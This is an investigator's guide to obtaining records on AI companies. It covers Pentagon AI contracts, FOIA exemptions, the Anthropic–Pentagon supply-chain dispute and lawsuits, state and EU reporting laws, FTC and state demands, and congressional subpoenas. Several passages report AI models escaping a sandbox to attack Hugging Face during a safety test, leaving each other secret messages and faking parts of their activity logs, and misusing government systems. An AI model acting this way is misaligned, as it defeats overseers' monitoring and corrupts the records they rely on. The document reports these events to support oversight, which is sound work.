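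Many purchases never appear under the AI company's name. Anthropic began supplying Claude to secure government systems through Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024, according to R&D World. CDAO's press release lists other routes, including Ask Sage, which gives military staff access to several companies' models, and the Maven Smart System, a military data platform. The government pays whoever runs the platform. Contractors must report many of their direct subcontracts, but not general supply arrangements that serve several contracts at once, and a subscription to an AI model could count as one of these arrangements.

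Public databases leave out classified contracts, so a missing entry does not show that no contract exists. Outsiders know about OpenAI's agreement for classified work mainly because OpenAI announced it.

Free and nearly free offers can also leave almost no spending to record. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, offered them ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA 2025). A similar $1 offer for Claude, sold only through the reseller Carahsoft, expired after 10 August 2026. Agencies generally don't have to report individual purchases this small. An investigator should look for what agencies paid once the offer ended, and search for Carahsoft as well as Anthropic. Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which may include free tools, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to.

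### Requesting the contract

A member of the public can best get the text by sending a freedom of information request to the agency that signed the agreement. The request should give the agreement number and ask for every modification, task order and usage policy that the agreement incorporates. The agency has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances, but requests to the Pentagon often take months, and complicated ones can take years. A requester can sue once the deadline has passed, as The Intercept did to get its documents.

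Companies rely most on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The agency normally invites a company to object before releasing the company's information, and the company can sue to stop the release if the agency rejects the objection.

The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had generally allowed agencies to withhold such information only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the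 promise is always necessary. Three justices would have required genuine harm.

This helps AI companies, which keep most commercial information private and no longer have to show that competitors would benefit from its release. But the exemption covers only information that came from the company. A clause that the Pentagon wrote and required every supplier to accept is hard to describe that way, though agencies and companies may argue that negotiated terms reveal the company's position. A company also can't plausibly call a clause confidential after publishing it. Under a 2016 law, agencies may withhold information only when they can foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds after *Argus Leader*.

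A separate exemption protects properly classified national security information. Judges usually defer to an agency's prediction that disclosure would cause harm. If a record's existence is itself classified, the agency can refuse even to confirm that the record exists. Otherwise, it must release any passages it can reasonably separate from the classified ones.

Other transaction agreements have extra protection from disclosure. Requesters cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to compel the release of a company's proposal and supporting documents, or of business plans and technical information it submitted in confidence, until five years after the Pentagon receives them. For the 2025 awards, that period lasts until about the middle of 2030. The provision does not mention the signed agreement, later modifications or the Pentagon's own evaluation of the work. A requester can ask for those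 separately so that a dispute over the proposal does not delay them.

### What the Anthropic dispute brought out

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The public knows this in detail because Anthropic sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) uses emails, sworn statements and the Pentagon's files to describe the negotiations.

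On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation, which Hegseth formally made on 3 March, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He used two powers to make it, one of which Congress created to prevent an "adversary" from sabotaging such systems.

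The court record adds facts that no spending database contains. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The companies whose platforms supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to that policy, so an investigator would need their contracts as well as the Pentagon's.

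The judge, Rita Lin, could also use the record to test what officials had written. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions. The two descriptions could give a committee very different impressions of how much control the company wanted. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

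### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline and published several clauses the next day. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

| Issue | Anthropic's position | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Anything its usage policy allows | "All lawful purposes", with the limits below |
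| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | By contract only | OpenAI runs the system in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its cleared staff stay involved |

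The weapons clause depends heavily on government policy. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of a particular weapon, the published wording might no longer prevent OpenAI's system from directing it. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later change. One published clause cites the January 2023 version of a Pentagon directive, but others refer only to "applicable" law, and OpenAI quotes no clause that excludes later changes. OpenAI also argues that its models run only in the cloud and so could not power fully autonomous weapons. A reader would need the whole agreement to check either claim.

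The terms also changed quickly. OpenAI added the wording on commercial data on 2 March, three days after reaching the deal. It also said then that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement, but it did not quote a clause saying so. A committee should therefore ask for every version of the agreement and for any promises made outside it. The "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out in The Intercept's copy, may explain how the safeguards in the last row of the table work in practice.

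### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the government's actions in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the 2010 law on supply chain risk. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

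The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law. In April the court declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

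On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. On that day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three similar rulings for the executive since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order has been on hold while the D.C. Circuit considers this case.

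After the two courts split in the spring, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies. The later rulings seem not to have changed this. Accounts conflict on whether the Pentagon ended its existing agreement with the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government argued in the California case that it had not terminated the company's federal contracts. The agreement's full list of modifications should show which account is right.

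### What Congress can see

GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, including commercially confidential ones that a freedom of information requester would not get. Its staff can read classified records if they have the right clearances. GAO can sue an agency that refuses access, with exceptions, notably for some intelligence activities.

GAO's access to a company's own files depends partly on the agreement. In 2025 the law generally required prototype agreements providing for payments of more than $5 million to include a clause letting GAO examine the records of the company and others doing the work, though the Pentagon could waive it. The 2025 awards have ceilings far above $5 million and initial obligations far below it, so a committee should check whether they include the clause. GAO works mainly on tasks that Congress sets by law or that committee leaders request, and it rarely has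 staff to spare for requests from individual members.

The House and Senate armed services committees oversee the Pentagon's programs and receive classified budget documents and closed briefings. The intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, which must keep them informed. If the National Security Agency bought an AI model for spying, the intelligence committees should be able to find out what it was for. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but a member outside these committees usually needs a committee's permission to read its classified files and may have no cleared staff to help. For a few of the most secret military programs, the Pentagon briefs only the leaders of the relevant committees.

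Official notice to a committee can leave out important reasoning. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain the Anthropic designation to several committees, and he sent them letters when he made it. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The letters did not describe any such measures that the Pentagon had considered, and Lin found nothing about them elsewhere in the Pentagon's record. A committee that wanted to test the decision needed the underlying file.

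Individual members of Congress have much weaker access than committees. The Freedom of Information Act does not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the Justice Department has long read this as covering only committee requests. A member acting alone may therefore get the same redacted pages as a journalist.

### Which terms need to stay secret?

The Pentagon has good reasons to withhold parts of these agreements. An adversary that knew which model a military system used, and what the system used it for, could try to feed the model misleading information. Details of networks and security tests could help someone break in. Competitors could use a company's detailed prices and technical proposals to underbid it, and some companies might then stop offering the Pentagon their best work.

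Usage limits are a harder case, because an adversary that knew exactly which requests a military model would refuse might be able to exploit the refusals. That is a reason to withhold detailed technical settings, but a weak reason to withhold general rules on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI has published its own rules, and in a public memo in January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

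Military secrecy also does not usually justify withholding the legal names of the parties to an unclassified agreement, its dates and ceiling, or the amounts obligated and paid. The same is true of terms that set who can grant exceptions, whether the company can check how the military uses its model, and what happens if either side breaks the agreement. For a classified agreement, the Pentagon could give these terms to the relevant committees and publish combined spending totals that do not reveal individual programs.

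The government's supporters have their own reason to want Congress to see these terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side argues that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. If so, the committees that fund the military need to know which other suppliers have kept such control.

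## What reporting laws and agency demands already bring out

A government office may already hold a record that a committee wants. California requires frontier AI companies to report certain incidents and to summarize the risks of models they use internally, and the European Union has a similar system. Federal and state agencies have also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigator who knows what these offices hold can request specific records by name and check whether the company tells the committee the same thing.

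### Three reporting laws

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (full text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that copy much of California's law. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

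The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance in some other way.

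| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
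| What they publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials get in confidence | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports and risk summaries | The full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
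| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law protects | Largely the same | Published summaries may omit commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
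| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

The European fines are by far the largest. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. The EU's AI Office also receives more material, because companies that signed the code must give it their full framework and a detailed report on each model, while California gets mostly summaries.

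The code also requires companies to report, within five days, a cyberattack by a model. It applies to models on the European market, so it probably doesn't cover the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It may cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part. OpenAI may therefore have had to report the attack in Europe, though it had no duty to do so in California.

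### What companies must write under SB 53

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of internal use. The company must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". If it makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. An investigator can compare successive versions to see which promises the company dropped.

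California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. But a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

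Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card counts as a report, so the law mostly requires what the leading companies already did. Developers don't have to publish a report for a model they keep inside the company.

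For those models, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments they have made, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. A committee should therefore ask for the assessments themselves and check whether the company assessed every important internal model. The bill's sponsors originally planned to make this information public. According to a California Legislature analysis, later amendments made it confidential and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

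SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. A committee interested in how the Pentagon uses a model will probably learn little from these filings.

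The redaction rules are more useful to an investigator. A company that blacks out part of a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Each redaction note therefore identifies a passage that the company must legally preserve.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports on internal use and whistleblower reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and citizens cannot get them through a public records request. Members of the public can report an incident through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

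### An attack that California's law did not cover

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

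The last category leaves out deception in a test that the developer designed to provoke it.

The state says none of these covered the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack fell outside the law because it killed or injured nobody and because it happened during a safety evaluation.

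Those reasons are weaker for the category on deception, which doesn't require an injury. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to tempt models into deceiving the company. METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could still reasonably decide that this behavior did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But a committee should ask whether the office reconsidered after METR published, and request the office's reasoning in writing.

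Outsiders do not know how many reports companies have filed. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing. The first official figures are due in a report on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires that report to combine the incidents and leave out names. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to keep the report very general to avoid identifying them.

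As far as public announcements show, no company has yet paid a penalty under SB 53, but Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI by other means. He announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also calls the company a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), a much older legal claim that does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

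OpenAI and Governor Gavin Newsom, who both opposed a stronger bill in 2024, now agree that California's AI law should cover more. OpenAI has asked the state to toughen the law, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Newsom, who vetoed the 2024 bill, ordered state agencies in September to draw up new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They have not yet changed companies' duties.

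California also has to decide how to apply its existing law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, identifies open questions such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic. New York may settle such questions faster. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, is in charge of the state's law, and the department has broad power to write rules. Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

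New York's shorter deadline could also produce earlier and rougher reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, treats the 72-hour limit as one of the main differences from California's law. A company often knows little about an incident after three days, so an investigator should ask for later corrections as well as the first report.

### The White House order

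The federal government had no comparable law on 9 October, when Anthropic told a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, that its models had misused government and other systems. In a statement that Curi and colleagues reproduce in full, the task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It also expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organizations and the public.

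The task force called this an obligation but did not define an incident, explain how soon "immediately" was, name a penalty, or cite a statute. It relied on national security and on a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called that accord "morally binding". A moral commitment gives the government little to enforce in court, and it does not cover companies that never signed.

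A president can direct federal agencies but generally needs authority from Congress to impose a new duty on private companies. When President Biden ordered AI developers to report safety test results in 2023, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the government certain powers over industry. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration might be able to use the same law, or write reporting duties into government contracts, but the October statement did neither.

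Companies have practical reasons to comply anyway. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline four months earlier. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sent legal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI five days after the statement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

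The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is responsible for building the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

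An investigator should find out which agency receives the reports, because the Freedom of Information Act covers the Pentagon and the FTC but not White House units that only advise the president. A journalist might therefore be able to request a report that Anthropic sent to the task force only if a covered agency holds it, and the usual exemptions would still apply.

### What the FTC and the states have demanded

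On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are binding demands for documents or testimony that an agency issues before any lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had issued the demands (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). They are part of an investigation that began in the summer.

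The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and details of the companies' privacy policies. The combination makes sense because the agency's main power here is over unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it would compare what a company told its customers with what the company did. A committee would find the same comparison useful. The FTC's files will probably contain much less on training data or military contracts, which have little to do with its case.

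A company that receives a demand can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it, and most companies negotiate over what to produce and when. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations. If those organizations include the vendors that run safety tests, the FTC could get logs that the developers do not have.

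On 12 June, New York Attorney General Letitia James served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 state attorneys general. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that they want records on advertising, the methods OpenAI uses to keep people engaged, and its handling of consumer and health data. They also want information on how ChatGPT treats children and older people, and on its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating "constructively". The subpoena came before the Hugging Face attack, so the coalition may not have records about it.

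Other states have asked about the attack itself. On 4 August, in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August and is examining whether OpenAI's failure to make its products safe broke the state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that it would share a technical report with government authorities and publish its findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A committee should ask for the version the authorities received and compare it with the one OpenAI published on 26 August.

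### When the material can reach a legislature

California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may, but do not have to, send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the state Legislature. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not list summaries of internal-use risk among the documents they may pass on, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict those summaries to staff who specifically need them. A state committee that wants the summaries may do better to demand them from the companies.

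Congress has a clearer route to the FTC's files. When a company gives the FTC documents in response to a demand, federal law exempts them from freedom of information requests and generally bars the agency from releasing them without the company's consent. But the FTC can still give them to either chamber of Congress or to a committee or subcommittee, though not to an individual member acting alone. If a committee requests material marked confidential, the FTC must tell the company immediately, which gives the company a chance to object.

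An open investigation is a more practical obstacle. An agency may ask a committee to wait, because releasing the agency's files could reveal its strategy or show witnesses what others have said. This concern is strongest for notes and memos by the agency's staff, and much weaker for a company's emails and test logs, which existed before the investigation. A committee that asks only for those company records has a better chance of getting them early.

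It should also avoid telling the agency how to decide. In *Pillsbury v. FTC* (1966), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because senators had pressed the commission's chairman about the merits of the case while it was pending. A company could cite similar questioning to challenge a later decision against it.

Criminal investigations are the hardest for legislatures to get information from. The federal rule on grand jury secrecy has no exception for Congress. However, the rule does not bind the company, and giving a grand jury a copy of a document does not make the company's own copy secret.

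State attorneys general have varying confidentiality rules and often keep documents private until they sue. A lawsuit makes more information public, starting with the complaint. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over the safety of its chatbot, and California's case followed in November. Exhibits that the parties file are usually public too, unless the judge seals them, so an investigator should check both dockets regularly.

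European officials also have a legal duty to keep what companies give them confidential, so a US committee is unlikely to get a model report from the AI Office. The committee can ask the company for the report instead. A good first request to any of these companies is for a copy of everything it has given any regulator about a particular model or incident. The company has already found, reviewed and produced those documents, so it cannot easily argue that the search would be too burdensome.

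### What the share offerings may add

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for share offerings in early June, at valuations that Harvey put at nearly $1 trillion each. Neither filing appears to have become public by early December 2026. The US securities regulator lets companies submit drafts privately, but a company must publish its filing and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares. The regulator's written questions and the company's answers normally become public after the offering.

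The filings should describe major lawsuits, investigations, important contracts and the main risks to the business. Harvey expects OpenAI's filing to mention the 42-state subpoena. A company can owe investors damages for a serious misstatement or omission, so its lawyers will check these passages more carefully than they would a blog post. The passages may still lack detail, because a company can warn that its models might cause harm without reporting any test results.

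The drafts may be the most useful part, because both companies first filed before the July incidents. An investigator will be able to see when each company added those incidents and what it told investors about the danger. If a company described the danger as serious to investors but called the same risk low in a system card, it would need to explain the difference.

### Regular reports or one-off demands?

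A regular reporting duty requires the same information from every company, even when nobody suspects a problem, which makes it possible to compare companies and notice changes. But legislators have to write the questions in advance, and in 2025 those in California did not anticipate an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Companies also write the reports themselves. With a one-off demand, an agency can obtain the original emails and logs and follow up on what it finds. However, agencies usually make these demands after the harm, and only of companies that have already attracted attention.

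Reporting laws and subpoenas work best together. For example, a committee can learn from a quarterly summary that a risk assessment exists, then subpoena the assessment, identifying it by its date.

Companies object that complying with these laws and demands takes staff away from safety work. The 50-page demands are a heavy burden. Regular reports can be much lighter, since California accepts a system card the company would have written anyway and applies most duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. A regular report that answers the obvious questions might also spare a company some later demands.

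A stronger objection is that the reports could leak. Foreign spies would value a collection of reports on what unreleased models can do, and a state emergency agency may be less able to protect it than the companies are. SB 53 reduces this risk by having companies submit summaries and restricting who can read them. Officials could also inspect the most sensitive details at the company without taking copies. But this secrecy means almost nobody can check whether the agency reads the reports or acts on them.

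Companies also complain that state rules conflict, though so far the conflict is fairly small. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will generally meet California's 15-day one too, and both states can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. The conflict could grow if California adopts its November recommendations on testing and shutdowns while other states choose different rules.

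### Federal proposals

Two federal proposals would replace some of these state rules, but neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. One is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), for three years the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

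Trahan's office said the bill would override California's training data law, AB 2013, and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current minimum for state laws "into a federal ceiling". The bill's daily penalties are an improvement on SB 53, since a company could treat a single $1 million fine as a minor cost. But states could no longer fix gaps quickly, and the Hugging Face attack exposed a large one within seven months of SB 53 taking effect.

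In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the bill that would let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. In September, the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests.

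In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must keep filing in California unless Congress or a judge lifts the requirement. If Congress overrides the state laws and the state duties end before the federal ones begin, companies could go for months without having to report anything to either government.

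## Issuing a congressional subpoena to an AI company

A congressional committee can order an AI company to hand over records on almost any subject on which Congress could pass a law, without waiting for a reporting law or an agency's investigation. But few legislators control that power, and the members who asked AI companies the most detailed safety questions in 2026 did not have it.

### Where the power comes from

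The Constitution does not mention investigations, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court held that Congress's power to legislate includes the power to investigate and to enforce demands for information, because Congress cannot write sensible laws about conditions it does not understand. A Senate committee examining how Attorney General Harry Daugherty ran the Justice Department had subpoenaed his brother Mally, an Ohio banker, and the Senate had him arrested when he failed to appear. The Senate had not said what law it was considering, but the Court presumed a legislative purpose because Congress can legislate on the department's work. It held that the inquiry was valid even if it might also expose wrongdoing.

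The Supreme Court set limits on congressional investigations in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). John Watkins, a union organizer, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own dealings with the Communist Party but would not name people he believed had left it. The Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating, so he could not judge whether its questions were pertinent. It added that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for exposure's sake, or act as a prosecutor. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a former college teacher who had refused to answer the same committee's questions. The subject of the investigation was clear this time, and the majority declined to examine the legislators' motives.

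A committee investigating an AI company therefore needs a subject on which Congress could legislate, authority from its chamber to investigate that subject, and demands relevant to it. Congress is already considering several AI bills, so the committee can easily show a legislative purpose, but it should still put that purpose in writing. In a May 2026 letter to OpenAI about conflicts of interest, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that its findings would inform possible legislation on such conflicts and on audits of nonprofits and start-ups. Promising only to investigate a company's "culpability", a word that House Democrats used in August, is riskier because it sounds like a prosecution. The same members also called for federal safety rules, which is a proper legislative purpose.

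Authority is harder to establish for a subpoena that covers all four kinds of record. In the House, the Judiciary Committee handles copyright, the Science Committee oversees NIST and therefore CAISI, and the Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon. But House rules let the Oversight Committee investigate any matter at any time. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has a similarly broad remit.

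Courts rarely stop a congressional subpoena in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group sued to keep a Senate subcommittee from getting its bank records. The Court ruled that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislators from being sued over their legislative work, barred the case against the senators. It also held that an inquiry can be legitimate even if it leads nowhere. A company that objects to a subpoena generally cannot sue the committee to block it, so it has to negotiate, or refuse and defend the refusal later.

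*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set a stricter test for congressional subpoenas seeking a president's personal records. House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records. The Court told judges to consider whether Congress needed the president's papers or could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had explained its legislative purpose, and how much the demand would burden the president. The Court worried that Congress could use subpoenas to gain power over a rival branch of government. That concern doesn't apply to a private company, so OpenAI's safety records fall under the ordinary test. Emails between the company and the White House are more complicated because the president might claim privilege over some of them, so a committee should request them in a separate item.

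### From a request letter to a public hearing

A committee usually follows the steps in the table below. The ranking member is the committee's senior member from the minority party.

| Step | What it produces | Who can take it in the House | Who can take it in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request letter | Whatever the company chooses to give | Any member | Any senator |
| Preservation demand | A warning not to delete records | Any member, though a chair's demand carries more weight | The same |
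| Briefing | An explanation, usually without a transcript | Any member can ask; committee leaders are likelier to get one | The same |
| Transcribed interview | A word-for-word record of voluntary answers, usually not under oath | Normally the chair, with staff from both parties present | The same |
| Subpoena | A binding order for documents or testimony | The committee by vote, or the chair alone if the committee has delegated the power, as most have | Each committee sets its own rules; many require a vote or the ranking member's agreement |
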